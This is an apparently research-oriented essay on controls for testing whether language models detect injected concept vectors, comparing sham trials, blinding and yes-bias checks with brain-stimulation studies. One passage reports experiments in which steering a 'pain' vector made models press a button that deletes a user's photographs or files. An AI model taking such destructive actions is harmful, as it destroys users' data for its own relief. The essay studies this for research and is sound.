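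One sentence in the prompt may have contributed. The accurate framing explained that half the trials would be controls, but then stated that "A concept has been injected into this message and the next", even when the researchers had injected nothing. A model that believes this sentence should answer "yes" every time, however good it is at detecting injections. Perhaps the document made it more credible to Llama. Changing "has been" to "may have been" would be an easy test of this explanation and a fairer instruction for both models.

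In Qwen2.5-72B, the presence of a document mattered more than its content. With the accurate framing, accuracy was 55% without a document and between 79% and 94% with any of the five. The pro-introspection document, at 88.6%, was within the range of the other four. Singh and colleagues found that this model almost never reported an injection, which they took as a failure to reproduce Lindsey's result. The methods differ in other ways, but the wording may account for much of the disagreement.

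Whether an announcement makes a model more inclined to say "yes" or better at detection therefore depends on the model. The same page of encouragement mostly improved detection in one model and mostly produced false reports in another.

### Why a vague question can do better

With the vague framing and no document, the smaller Qwen model was 68% accurate. Every document raised its accuracy, and meaningless filler raised it most, to 84%. With the accurate framing, filler made little difference.

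Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two explanations that they have not tested. Talk of manipulating a model's internals may trigger denials it learned in training, while a question about salience avoids them. Or the model may find it easier to represent what is prominent than what someone has done to its activations.

The success of the vague framing is also less impressive than it looks. If a concept lingers in the stored results, the model can correctly report that something seems salient without detecting the intervention. The researchers acknowledge this problem. It also affects "What are you thinking about?", and it makes 84% on the vague question hard to compare with 70% on the question about an injected thought.

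The benefit of filler might come from a larger dose. All the documents were in the first message, and the researchers injected the vector throughout that message, so a longer document meant more injected tokens. Matching the filler's length controls for this when comparing documents, but not when comparing a document with none. An experimenter could separate the effect of filler from the effect of dose by injecting into the same short passage each time and placing the filler outside it.

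A longer prompt can also make a model report fewer injections. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B reported fewer injections at early layers when they asked it about another model instead of itself, and they took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. But the question about another model used a much longer prompt. When they wrote similarly long prompts about the model itself, it also reported fewer injections, and they withdrew the interpretation. A later version with a short prompt still showed a gap between the two questions, though they trust it less than they once did because the results are so sensitive to wording.

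Comparisons between framings are harder to interpret than comparisons between documents, because the framings differ in several ways at once. The accurate and vague ones differ in the intervention described, the question asked and the claims made about the current trial. Still, with the pro-introspection document, the inaccurate framing reached 84%, compared with 70% for the accurate one, so the model didn't need a correct account of the mechanism to give useful answers.

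A model may also need to be told where the injection is. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), a forerunner of the study, describes a mistake made while debugging. The model was told that the injection covered only the text between the brackets in its short reply, but it also covered the whole first message. With this wrong description, the probability of "yes" for the concept "cat" fell from 53% to 22% when there was an injection and rose from 0.8% to 3.3% when there was none. This is one concept and one pair of prompts, but it is a good reason to check that the instructions match what the code does.

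### Announcing the wrong concept

A model might say "yes" as a pretext for mentioning the injected concept. Giving it permission to discuss any concept tests this only partly, because the vector might still make claiming detection the most natural way to introduce the concept. Critics of the experiment have therefore suggested announcing one concept and injecting another. For example, the experimenter might say that some trials contain an injected thought about bread, inject "dust", and ask whether the model detects an injected thought.

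A model inclined to mention dust now has less reason to say "yes", since that would seem to commit it to talking about bread. The possible explanations lead to different patterns of answers.

| What produces the answer | Likely answer when the prompt mentions bread and the vector is for dust |
|---|---|
| A wish to talk about the injected concept | "No", perhaps followed by talk of dust |
| Suggestion from the prompt | "Yes, bread", just as often with no injection |
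| Detection of a disturbance but not its content | "Yes, bread", more often than with no injection |
| Recognition of the injected concept | "Yes, but it seems to be about dust" |

The question must let the model report a thought other than the one the question names. If the experimenter injects a thought about dust but asks whether the model detects "the thought about bread", a model that recognises dust should say "no", and the experimenter would count its correct answer as a miss. It would be safer to ask whether the model detects any injected thought, about bread or anything else.

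Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest is by Lederman and Mahowald, who replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the word they were going to inject, such as "Bread." This put the concept in the conversation without telling the model that it was the injected thought. When the word appeared without an injection, neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever reported one, so an out-of-place word alone wasn't enough to cause false positives.

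On injection trials, the visible word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect it. Qwen's largest gain in correct naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection, at a different layer, was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Llama's gains were smaller. The models may have detected a disturbance and then used the text to guess what it was.

The visible word always matched the injected one, so the experiment can't show why detection improved. The match may have mattered, or any strange word may have made the models more likely to report an injection when there was one. Shuffling the words so that "Bread." sometimes precedes an injection of "dust" would distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether the models name the visible word, as expected if they detect a disturbance but not which word was injected.

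In a full version of the experiment, each word would be the announced concept, the injected concept and neither in equal numbers of trials. Otherwise, if a model tends to guess "bread", announcing bread could appear to influence its answers. The no-injection trials need the same announcements, because some words may be easier to suggest than others.

### Choosing the wordings to test

The right prompt depends on the claim. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model can ever detect an injection can fairly search for the prompt that helps it most. Testing whether the model would report an injection without being warned requires a prompt that doesn't announce one, even if the hit rate is low. A result from a prompt chosen to help the model doesn't show what it will say in ordinary use.

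A reasonable starting set would vary four things one at a time: whether there is an announcement, how many trials it says are real, whether it encourages the model to believe that detection is possible, and how the question asks for an answer. Each version should also have a few paraphrases. A document arguing that models can't detect injections would make the effect of encouragement clearer, but none of the 24 prompts in the grid includes one. If that document lowered false positives without changing hits, it would be a more useful instruction than encouragement.

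If the rate of "yes" answers keeps changing with the exact wording of the prompt, the experimenter can also stop asking whether there was an injection. Hahami and colleagues tell the model that one of several sentences contains an injected thought, begin its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and ask which sentence it is. Suggestion can't inflate the score by producing more "yes" answers, because the experimenter has supplied the "yes". But the experiment no longer tests whether the model would report an injection by itself. The experimenter still needs trials without an injection, to check whether the model favors the first sentence or some particular wording.

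### A separate false-positive rate for each prompt

Every prompt needs its own no-injection trials because the false-positive rate can change as much as the hit rate. For the smaller Qwen model, swapping one document for another moved the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 47%. Subtracting the rate measured under the standard prompt would have made the poetic document look like a success.

Reading probabilities directly means these trials take very little compute, but repeating a no-injection trial only repeats the same calculation. Reading ten paraphrases of the prompt once each would be more useful than reading the original a thousand times.

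### Fresh trials for the chosen prompt

Picking the best of many prompts also inflates the reported success rate. Suppose an experimenter tries 24 prompts with 50 injection trials each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 20%. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will succeed on about 16 of its 50 trials, or 32%, and the excess over 20% will be due to luck.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of trials and test it on another. Singh and colleagues did something similar for the injection settings. They searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, then reran those settings with 250 samples per concept. For the wording, however, they tried two versions of each prompt and showed in their main results the one that reproduced Lindsey's finding. This could make the models look better at ordinary detection than they are. It does not weaken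 the study's main argument that these models still fail a harder test, and the other versions gave results consistent with that argument.

New samples remove the luck of sampling, but a prompt may also suit the particular concepts used to choose it, so the final test should use new concepts too. Vogel searched all the ranges of layers for one that made the model likely to report "cat", then tried a near-optimal range on "bread". The probability of "yes" rose from 53% to 89% for "cat" and from 20% to 73% for "bread". The improvement wasn't limited to "cat", though one extra concept is a small test compared with the 100 that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used.

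Experiments that train a model to detect injections need three sets of concepts, one for training, one for choosing which version of the model to keep, and one for the final score. *Steering Awareness* (2025) saved a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and kept the one with the best detection rate on 50 concepts left out of training. Because those 50 concepts influenced the choice, a fair final score has to come from other concepts. The main test question was also the most common question in the training data, so success on it can't show how the model would answer a differently worded question.

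Choosing a prompt by detection rate alone could favor one that mostly encourages false reports. The experimenter should choose the prompt whose answers best separate injection trials from sham trials, then measure the detection and false-report rates again on new concepts and new paraphrases. Publishing the results for the rejected prompts lets readers see how much the finding depends on the chosen prompt.

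## Hiding the condition from subject, examiner and rater

Even with neutral instructions, a subject may work out which trials are real. A patient may feel a muscle twitch only when the current is on, and a model can read its last answer, which may have kept returning to an injected concept such as bread. The sham trials are then no longer a fair comparison.

### Single and double blinding

In a single-blind experiment the subject doesn't know which trials are real, but the staff do. In a double-blind experiment the people who question the subject or score the answers don't know either. Researchers use "double-blind" loosely, often for trials in which at least one member of staff knows which trials are real, so listing who knew what is more informative.

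The person who operates a brain stimulator usually has to know whether it is on, to choose the settings and react if they cause harm. The usual solution, as in Mercado's experiment on Parkinson's disease, is to have someone else examine the patient. This works only if the operator and examiner don't discuss the patient's condition, and the patient can't tell from the operator's expression whether the stimulator is on.

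With scalp stimulation, even the operator can be kept from knowing whether a session is real or sham. Greinacher, Buhôt and colleagues (2019), in *The time course of ineffective sham‐blinding*, used a device that starts a real or a sham session when the operator types a five-digit code. The screen looks the same in both cases, with a ten-minute countdown and a live reading of electrical resistance. The key to the codes was on a computer that the experimenters couldn't access.

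Alexander, Alagapan and colleagues (2019), in *Double-blind, randomized pilot clinical trial targeting alpha oscillations*, also used codes. Their software recorded the current delivered in each session so that a colleague outside the study could check it. This is sensible because in a well-blinded study nobody in the room would notice if a code started the wrong condition.

Software could choose between real and sham trials during surgical mapping too. A clinician has to watch the brain recording for after-discharges, and will know which trials are real because the current usually leaves a visible trace on the recording. But the person who talks to the patient doesn't need to see the screen, so they can stay blind to the condition.

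### Cues at the bedside

An awake patient has plenty to go on besides the current's effect on the brain.

| Cue | How it can give a trial away | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | A click, a tone or a spoken setting comes only with real current | Make the same sounds and announcements on shams |
| Timing | The question comes later after a sham, or every fifth trial is a sham | Fix the delay before the question and randomize the order |
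| Examiner's manner | The examiner leans in or glances at the monitor only when current flows | Have someone who doesn't know the condition ask a fixed first question |
| Bodily sensations | The current makes the jaw twitch or hurts the membrane around the brain | Compare with a site that causes the same sensation |

Bodily sensations are the hardest to hide because a sham can't imitate them. Suppose stimulation at one site makes the patient's jaw twitch, and the patient also reports dread. The patient can tell from the twitch that the current is on, so expectation might have caused the dread. If stimulating a neighbouring site produces the same twitch but the patient reports no dread, expectation becomes a poor explanation.

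Blinding in mapping also differs slightly from blinding in a treatment trial, such as one for depression, where it is a problem if patients can tell real stimulation from sham. The examiner in a mapping study hopes to measure whether patients can tell them apart, so blinding aims to remove every cue except the effect under study. The same is true when the subject is a model.

### Two trials of deep brain stimulation for depression

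A sham in a treatment trial has to stay convincing for months. Two well-known trials of deep brain stimulation for severe depression managed to run such a sham, and neither found a benefit from active stimulation compared with sham.

The larger trial, BROADEN, targeted the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017), 90 patients had electrodes implanted, and two weeks later a computer assigned 60 of them to stimulation and 30 to sham for six months. One programmer at each hospital knew the assignments, but the patients and the rest of the team did not. Sham patients came in for similar programming visits.

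Experts chose the electrode contacts from brain scans instead of testing them on the patient, and the surgeons delivered no current during the operation. This probably helped the blinding, because patients in the sham group had never felt the stimulation and so had no earlier experience of it to compare with the sham.

Twelve of the 60 stimulated patients responded (20%), against 5 of the 30 sham patients (17%). A response meant a fall of at least 40% in the depression score, averaged over months four to six, with no decline in general functioning. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points in favour of the sham to 18 in favour of stimulation, so a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers had hoped for a difference of more than 21 points and had planned for 201 patients, but these results come from an interim analysis.

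RECLAIM, the other trial, targeted the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and had a double-blind phase of 16 weeks. It enrolled only 30 of a planned 208 patients, as NEJM Journal Watch notes. *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum*, a review, reports that 3 of 15 stimulated patients and 2 of 14 sham patients responded, with response this time defined as a fall in score of at least 50%. Average scores fell by 8 points with stimulation and 9 points with sham. A trial this small could easily miss a useful effect, but the improvement under sham shows how misleading the stimulated group's results would have been alone.

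Earlier studies of BROADEN's target, in which everyone knew the stimulator was on, had reported responses in about half of patients at six months. Expectation may account for much of the gap between those results and BROADEN's, though BROADEN's patients had also been depressed for longer on average. Blinding may itself weaken a treatment, since patients can benefit less when they are unsure whether they are receiving it, as Devos, Temel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Methodological Considerations for Setting Up Deep Brain Stimulation Studies for New Indications*.

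BROADEN's published methods don't mention asking patients which group they thought they were in. This would be a serious gap if the trial had found a benefit. It matters less for a negative result, because patients who recognize a sham usually make the treatment look better than it is.

### What a patient's guess measures

Other trials did ask patients to guess their condition. In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder*, Raymaekers, Luyten and colleagues (2017) spent months adjusting the stimulation openly, then switched it on for one week and off for another in random order. Five of six patients correctly guessed which week was which. In a second, longer comparison that included another brain target, four of five could tell whether they were being stimulated.

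Six patients guessing at random would do this well about 11% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that they could tell the condition. The reasons they gave are more persuasive. They recognised a change in mood, or mild side effects they remembered from the open phase. One patient who got worse under stimulation also knew it was on, so improvement wasn't the only clue.

Open adjustment finds settings that work, which BROADEN's fixed procedure may have failed to do, but it also teaches patients what the current feels like. A trial protocol for chronic pain, *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, sets the voltage to zero between the adjustment phase and the blinded phase so that the memory of stimulation is less fresh. Another approach is to hide the sham among several real settings. *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation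 (DBS) for Intractable Depression* describes a study of four patients in which the frequency changed every week, in random order, among 0, 5, 20, 50, 130 and 185 pulses per second, so a patient who noticed a change couldn't conclude that the stimulator had been turned off.

Patients may guess their treatment correctly even when the blinding hasn't failed, because they may infer it from how they feel, as they could in the sham surgery trial. In *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression*, patients guessed no better than chance over eight blinded weeks. One sham patient who improved a lot was wrongly convinced that the stimulator was on, and a stimulated patient who felt no early benefit was wrongly convinced that it was off.

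It helps to ask participants early which condition they think they are in, and why. *Blinding integrity of dorsomedial prefrontal intermittent theta burst stimulation in depression* (Bengtsson, Frick and Gingnell, 2023) reports a trial of magnetic stimulation in which 74% of 49 patients guessed correctly after a single session, 64% after the fifth and 56% after the last. Asking only at the end, as many trials do, would have made the blinding look successful. Patients probably based their early guesses on how the pulses felt, even though the sham included mild electrical stimulation of the skin to imitate that feeling.

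### Scalp stimulation that people can feel

With direct current through the scalp, most of the tingling comes at the start. In the standard sham, the device therefore turns the current up, leaves it on briefly and turns it down again. Researchers hope people won't notice the current has stopped.

Greinacher and colleagues tested this with 32 volunteers, who each had ten minutes of a weak 1 mA current on one day and a sham with only 20 seconds of it on another. Every 30 seconds, the volunteers reported whether they thought the stimulation was on and how sure they were. For the first minute and a half, they were confident that it was on in both sessions. By two minutes they were confident that the sham had stopped, while under the real current they still tended to say it was on. The ratings differed clearly for a total of five minutes. Afterwards, 25 of the 32 (78%) correctly identified the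 sham session.

The current had no effect on the volunteers' reaction times, so the failed blinding didn't produce a false result in this case. But they had little idea what the current was supposed to do, unlike a depressed patient who hopes it will help them recover.

In a depression trial, *Optimized multichannel 4 mA vs conventional transcranial direct current stimulation*, Salehinejad, Abdi and colleagues (2026) gave patients 30 sessions of either 4 mA through seven small electrodes, 2 mA through two large ones, or a sham with the two large ones. Three months after treatment, they asked the 60 patients who had completed it whether they had received no stimulation, mild stimulation or intense stimulation.

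| Group | Thought they had been stimulated | Responded to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mA | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 2 mA | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sham | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Salehinejad and colleagues scored the guesses with Bang's blinding index, which here is twice the share of correct guesses, minus one. Random guessing would give 0, all correct guesses 1 and all wrong guesses −1. The 4 mA group scored 0.90, the 2 mA group 0.20 and the sham group −0.60. They conclude that blinding failed only in the 4 mA group.

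Looking at one group at a time is a bit misleading, though. Most sham patients also thought they had been stimulated, and the number who thought so differed by only three between the 4 mA and sham groups. A difference that small can't easily explain why 75% responded in one group and 20% in the other.

There are better reasons to worry about expectation in this trial. The 4 mA patients had more itching, tingling and burning, so they may have believed more firmly that their treatment was powerful. They also had a different cap and machine from the other groups, so whoever fitted the electrodes could see who was getting the new treatment. And patients were asked to guess their treatment only after they had known for months whether they felt better. Salehinejad and colleagues waited because they thought getting used to the sensations would bias the answers, but Bengtsson's results suggest that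 asking early is more likely to catch a problem.

Within the 4 mA group, patients who thought the stimulation was intense improved no more than those who thought it was mild. This is somewhat reassuring, but with 20 patients a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. A sham with the same seven-electrode cap would have addressed most of these concerns.

Some studies report no problem with blinding. In *Investigating the Effects of Anodal Transcranial Pulsed Current Stimulation*, 18 volunteers tried five conditions and named the right type of stimulation only 28% of the time. But they were allowed to answer "cannot say", which lowers the score without showing that they had no idea which type they had received.

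Experimenters can sometimes mask a predictable sensation. Alternating current can make people see flickers of light, so Alexander and colleagues had everyone watch a video of a coral reef during the sessions.

### A model's own words

A model's main cue is the text it writes while the vector is active, and this text alone can produce high scores. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, had small models do neutral tasks while he injected vectors for topics such as the ocean and bread, then had them choose which of two topics was closer to the injected pattern. At the higher doses, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 88% to 97% of trials. It did equally well with no vector, as long as it could see its earlier answer, because that answer mentioned the ocean or bread.

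Lindsey's rule that the model must claim detection no later than it names the concept removes the most obvious form of this cue, because a model can't infer an injection from a word it hasn't written yet. But the rule works only if the conversation contains no earlier text written while the vector was applied. If the model has already completed a task under injection, its first sentence about the injection may be based on that text.

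Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid the problem by scripting the model's reply and removing the vector before the question, so the visible text is identical on every trial. The model therefore has to report on an injection that has already ended, and it may fail because it cannot recover the information afterwards.

One compromise is to inject only while the model reads the task, then let it write its own answer without the vector. When Ferrara tried this on Llama, 59% of the answers were word for word the same as on sham trials, compared with 17% when the vector stayed on during the answer. An experimenter could analyse the identical answers separately, since they contain no clue to the condition. But they come from the trials on which the injection had the least effect, so a poor result on them wouldn't mean much.

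The text-only control works even when the vector changes what the model writes. The model first does its task with the vector on, and the experimenter saves the transcript. The experimenter then gives the transcript back to the model, with the vector applied to the same words as before, and asks what changed. The experimenter also asks the same question about the same transcript without the vector. The model sees the same words both times, so a difference between its two reports has to come from the injected state.

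### Ferrara's test of a pain direction

Ferrara built his study around this comparison. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported that language models contain a "pain direction", a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Adding it made specially trained models much more likely to press a button that would delete a user's photographs. Ferrara wanted to know whether a model would report pain when this vector was added.

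He tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that the earlier researchers had trained to stop the model from denying that it has feelings. Each model did 120 everyday tasks with a vector for pain, sadness or fear, with a random vector matched for how much it disrupted the output, or with no vector. The doses ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 times the typical length of the model's activations.

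The model then chose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Ferrara worded the question in three ways. One described a research check in which someone may have altered the model's activations, another announced an injected pattern much as Lindsey had, and the third asked how the model felt right now.

The models hardly ever named the injected pain. The two smaller models and the 7B adapter version were tested in 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, and 35 of these produced no correct reports in 120 trials. The exception was Llama at the highest dose with the announcement of an injected pattern. It named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain, with or without its adapter.

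With sadness and fear included, there are 108 combinations. In 106 of them, the model never got the emotion right with the vector and wrong without it on the same trial. Zero in 120 trials puts the true rate below 2.5%, by the same calculation as for no-injection trials.

Llama showed a faint sign of noticing something at the highest dose of the pain vector, again with the announcement. On 8 trials it reported some change with the vector but not from the text, and on no trials did the reverse happen. One result like this among 108 is weak evidence, and Llama didn't call the change pain in those trials.

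With the announcement, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B never reported "a pattern with no emotional character". With the adapter, it did so in at least 90% of trials, and at the same rate on sham trials as on injection trials. The adapter had therefore mostly replaced one default answer with another. Without the sham trials, the experimenters might have concluded that the adapter enabled the model to report what it detected.

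In another experiment, the text-only control showed an effect in the opposite direction. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-7B a choice between a button that did nothing and one that would relieve its pain but destroy the user's files or photographs. After the model had pressed a harmful button under the pain vector, it named pain in 5.8% of reports when the vector was reapplied and in 15.2% when it had only the transcript. It almost never named pain after ordinary tasks, but the description of the button had mentioned pain, and reapplying the vector made the model less likely to repeat it.

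### Asking while the vector is still on

In those experiments the vector was off while the model answered. Perhaps a model can describe a state only while in that state. So Ferrara also left the vector on throughout the question and the report.

Another problem is that a vector that pushes a model towards gloomy language will make any answer gloomy. To control for this, he kept the vector on and had the same model judge the emotional tone of a passage attributed to "another person". The passage was really the model's own answer to the task from a sham trial, so its tone was neutral. If the model calls this passage painful, the vector is biasing its judgement, and may also be biasing its descriptions of itself.

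At a dose of 0.6, close to the one in the original button experiments, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports about themselves. At 1.5, Llama named it in 37.8% of these reports, but it also found pain in the neutral passage 38.3% of the time. Comparing the self-reports only with the sham rate, which was below 1% in the main experiment, would make them look like a striking discovery.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +10 percentage points, so there could still be some real self-report. Ferrara accepts that the comparison is weak at this dose, because the models had largely stopped answering the question. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about being worthless when he asked how it felt, and wrote much the same when he asked about a passage describing a kitchen table. The lower dose is more informative because the models could still answer properly, and at that dose they almost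 never mentioned pain.

For fear and sadness, however, the models' answers about themselves named the injected emotion more often than their answers about the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, and less often in 2. The biggest gap was for fear in Qwen2.5-7B at the high dose, 37.2% against 7.5%.

This may be a trace of genuine self-report, but the vector can more easily influence the model's answer about its own state, because that question comes without a text that supports a particular answer, such as a neutral passage about a table. A closer comparison would be to ask the steered model how a stranger is feeling, with no passage to read. If it said "afraid" as often as it does about itself, self-knowledge would not explain the gap.

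### A fresh reader

The text-only control can underestimate how much the text reveals, because a model that habitually denies having feelings may answer "nothing" even when its own words express many. To check for this, Ferrara gave the altered answers to a model with no vector and presented them as someone else's writing.

At the highest dose, this reader found pain in 15% to 79% of the pain-steered answers, depending on the model that wrote them. When the question was about the model's own state, the same kind of text led to a report of pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. So the text often contained the clue, but the models didn't use it when describing themselves.

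The two controls therefore answer different objections. The text-only report is the right baseline for measuring what the vector adds, because it uses the same question as the main report. The reader control shows how much an outsider could work out from the text. Suppose a model named pain in 30% of reports with the vector, 2% from the text alone and 60% as a reader. The vector would clearly have made a difference, but perhaps only by making the model less prone to denial, so that it could then infer the answer from the text. Ruling that out would require a version with fixed text.

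### Blinding the rater

Someone has to decide what a free-form answer means, and a rater who knows that a vector was on may read a detection into a vague remark. Ferrara used a language model from a different family as the judge and, for free-text descriptions, showed it only the statement. No human checked the judge's decisions, which matters most at the high dose with the vector left on. There, 65% to 100% of reports about the model's own state under the pain vector had no usable category until the judge assigned one.

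Even without the label, a rater can sometimes guess that something was injected, for example when the model answers a simple question with three sentences of despair. Mixing answers from real, sham and text-only trials in random order helps, as does setting the scoring rules in advance. If the rater only has to decide whether the model claimed to detect something, the experimenter can also hide the words that name the concept.

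The same procedure suits patients' reports. A rater could score transcripts like those of Lyu and colleagues without knowing the electrode or current and without seeing the neighbouring trials. The examiner's follow-up questions should also be removed, at least for the first scoring, because an examiner who knows that the current was on may ask more of them. The rater can then also guess which of a few trials used real stimulation. If those guesses beat chance on transcripts where the patient reported nothing, something in the examiner's words reveals the condition.

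## Ruling out a push towards "yes" and general disturbance

Blinding removes the cues that a subject could use to tell real trials from sham ones, but not the effects of the injection itself. The injection may make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, or lead it to report any strong disturbance. No-injection trials reveal neither problem. The experimenter can separate these explanations from real detection only by injecting a vector and changing the question, or by disturbing the model in some other way.

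### Questions whose answer is "no"

The simplest check for a push towards "yes" is to inject the vector as usual and ask something unrelated whose correct answer is "no". Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and saw no rise in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald ran a larger version on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 20 questions such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. For each model, they used the ten concepts it had detected most often, which makes the test stricter. Each model answered each question 750 times under injection, across the ten concepts, 15 layers and five strengths.

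Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the 20 questions. With an injection, it said "yes" to 17 of those 18 in fewer than 3% of trials each, and in 0.6% on average. Even if all of those "yes" answers came from a single layer, the rate there would be about 9%, far below the 53.9% of trials in which Qwen claimed to detect a thought at its best layer. The remaining question, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", reached 22.7% and may be related to the model's habit of naming apples. Llama's only notable rise was on whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%.

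Without an injection, Qwen answered "yes" to the other two questions, which asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire can destroy a diamond. Under injection, it answered "yes" to these only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. The injection may have made the model less certain of both its "yes" and "no" answers, instead of pushing it towards "yes". But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been uncertain about these two from the start.

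An examiner could use the same control with a patient by asking, during real stimulation, about something that plainly hasn't happened. This would be most useful at sites where the current confuses the patient.

### A push that the answers hide

Counting answers can miss a real push. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If the model is choosing only between "yes" and "no", the gap L between their logits fixes the probability of "yes":

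P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose an injection raises L by 3 on every question. A question about whether humans can breathe underwater might start at −8 and move to −5, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.7%. A question about injected thoughts might start at −2 and move to 1, which raises the probability from 12% to 73%. An experimenter who counted answers would see almost no effect on the first question and a large one on the second, although the push was the same. Lindsey's null result comes from counting answers, so it doesn't rule out an equal push towards "yes" on every question.

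Hahami and colleagues compared the logits instead and found the nearly identical shifts on detection and factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, the detection question started at −3.96. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised it by 3.19, to −0.77. By the formula above, the probability of "yes" rose from about 2% to about 32%, so the model would still have said "no" more often. The paper nevertheless gives an adjusted accuracy of 97.3% for this setting, because it subtracts the model's starting preference before deciding whether an answer counts as a detection. The factual questions rose by almost the same amount, so this figure does not show near-perfect detection.

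Averaged over the five strengths, injections at layers 0 and 4 pushed answers towards "yes", while those at layer 8 and beyond pushed them towards "no", by up to about 0.4. In both cases, the two kinds of question shifted by similar amounts, with an average difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03. This result is worth checking with other wordings.

In 2026 an independent researcher made the same comparison in 14 open models from five families. On average, the detection question moved towards "yes" by only 0.013 more than the factual ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.16. But the difference varied widely between models. It was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 in one with 32 billion. With so much variation, an average near zero doesn't show that no model can detect an injection, and the narrow interval is little help in predicting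 the result for another model.

In the same sweep, injections tended to shrink the gap between "yes" and "no", moving firm "no" answers towards "yes" and firm "yes" answers towards "no". This fits Qwen's answers about diamonds and old conversations, and it makes the result of subtracting the control harder to interpret. If an injection shrinks every gap by 30%, the control question "Is the Earth flat?", starting at −10, rises by 3, while the detection question, starting at −4, rises by only 1.2. If real detection adds another 1.8 to the detection question, both questions rise by 3, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the model detected nothing.

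The control questions therefore need to start at about the same gap as the detection question. The experimenter can also reverse the question by asking whether this was a control trial, so a model that detects the injection has to say "no". The sweep included this version, with mixed results across models.

### A correlation of 0.999

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, trains small models to locate an injection. It also shows how easy the comparison is to misread. The main text reports a correlation of 0.999 between the detection shift and the factual shift in Llama 3.1 8B, with an average difference of −0.006, and reasonably concludes that the yes-or-no question can't be trusted in small models. An appendix reports the same correlation for a control question about whether the model believes that 1+1=3, but concludes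 that there is no affirmative bias and that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A correlation of 0.999 means that "yes" responses to the two questions rise and fall together as the layer and strength change, which is what a bias towards "yes" would produce. If "yes" responses rose on the detection question but barely changed on the control question, that would be evidence against a bias.

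A high correlation doesn't prove that bias explains the whole shift towards "yes" on the detection question. If that shift were always twice as large as the shift on the control, the correlation would be perfect, but half of the detection shift would still need another explanation. The useful figure is the difference between the two shifts, which is about zero in the main text.

The appendix also gives −0.006 as the average signal on the control question itself and presents this as evidence that the control was unaffected. But it defines the signal as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a value near zero would mean that the injection had a drastic effect, leaving the model undecided about whether 1+1=3. The figure and its spread are identical to those that the main text gives for the difference between the two questions, even though the appendix lists other layers and strengths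 of up to 250 instead of 5. Most likely, someone attached the earlier result to the wrong quantity, so the main text's reading is the one to rely on.

### Hands, a cow and another model

Unlike a factual question about penguins, the detection prompt describes an experiment in which half the trials are real, and its question is about something strange. An injection might make "yes" more likely only in that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald kept the format and changed the claim. In one version, the researcher says they can give the model hands that it can feel. In another, the claim is that Donald Trump may be injecting thoughts into a cow.

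Without an injection, Qwen3-235B always answered "no" to the question about the cow. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of its coherent answers, and it claimed to feel hands in 29%. The format clearly matters, since almost none of the plain factual questions came near these rates. But at similar settings the model reported injected thoughts on roughly 30% to 60% of trials, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains.

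The conclusion is plausible, but it is weakened because the controls are absurd. It may take a stronger push to make a model say that it has hands than to make it say that a researcher has altered its activations, so the same push would produce fewer "yes" answers about hands. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that plausibility affects the answers and see the pattern as consistent with genuine access, but it is just as consistent with a push that works best on believable claims. A better control would be a believable but false claim, such as that the researcher has moved the model to a different server on half the trials.

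In one control, the model reads a transcript in which a researcher questions another AI, and says whether that AI had a thought injected. The vector goes into the model that is answering, and nothing in the transcript indicates the right answer. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence that it detected the injection. At layers 20 to 35, with strong injections, it said "yes" more often about itself than about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald used only those settings when they measured how soon the model names a concept.

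Even there, part of the gap came from the length of the transcript prompt. With a shorter prompt, reports about the other model became much more common, though often still significantly less common than the model's reports about itself.

A "yes" about the other model doesn't have to come from a push, though. A model that notices something odd in its own processing might take it as a sign that something odd happened in the transcript. Equal rates for the two questions therefore show that "yes" doesn't specifically mean "I was injected", but the model may still have noticed something.

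### Tasks that "yes" cannot answer

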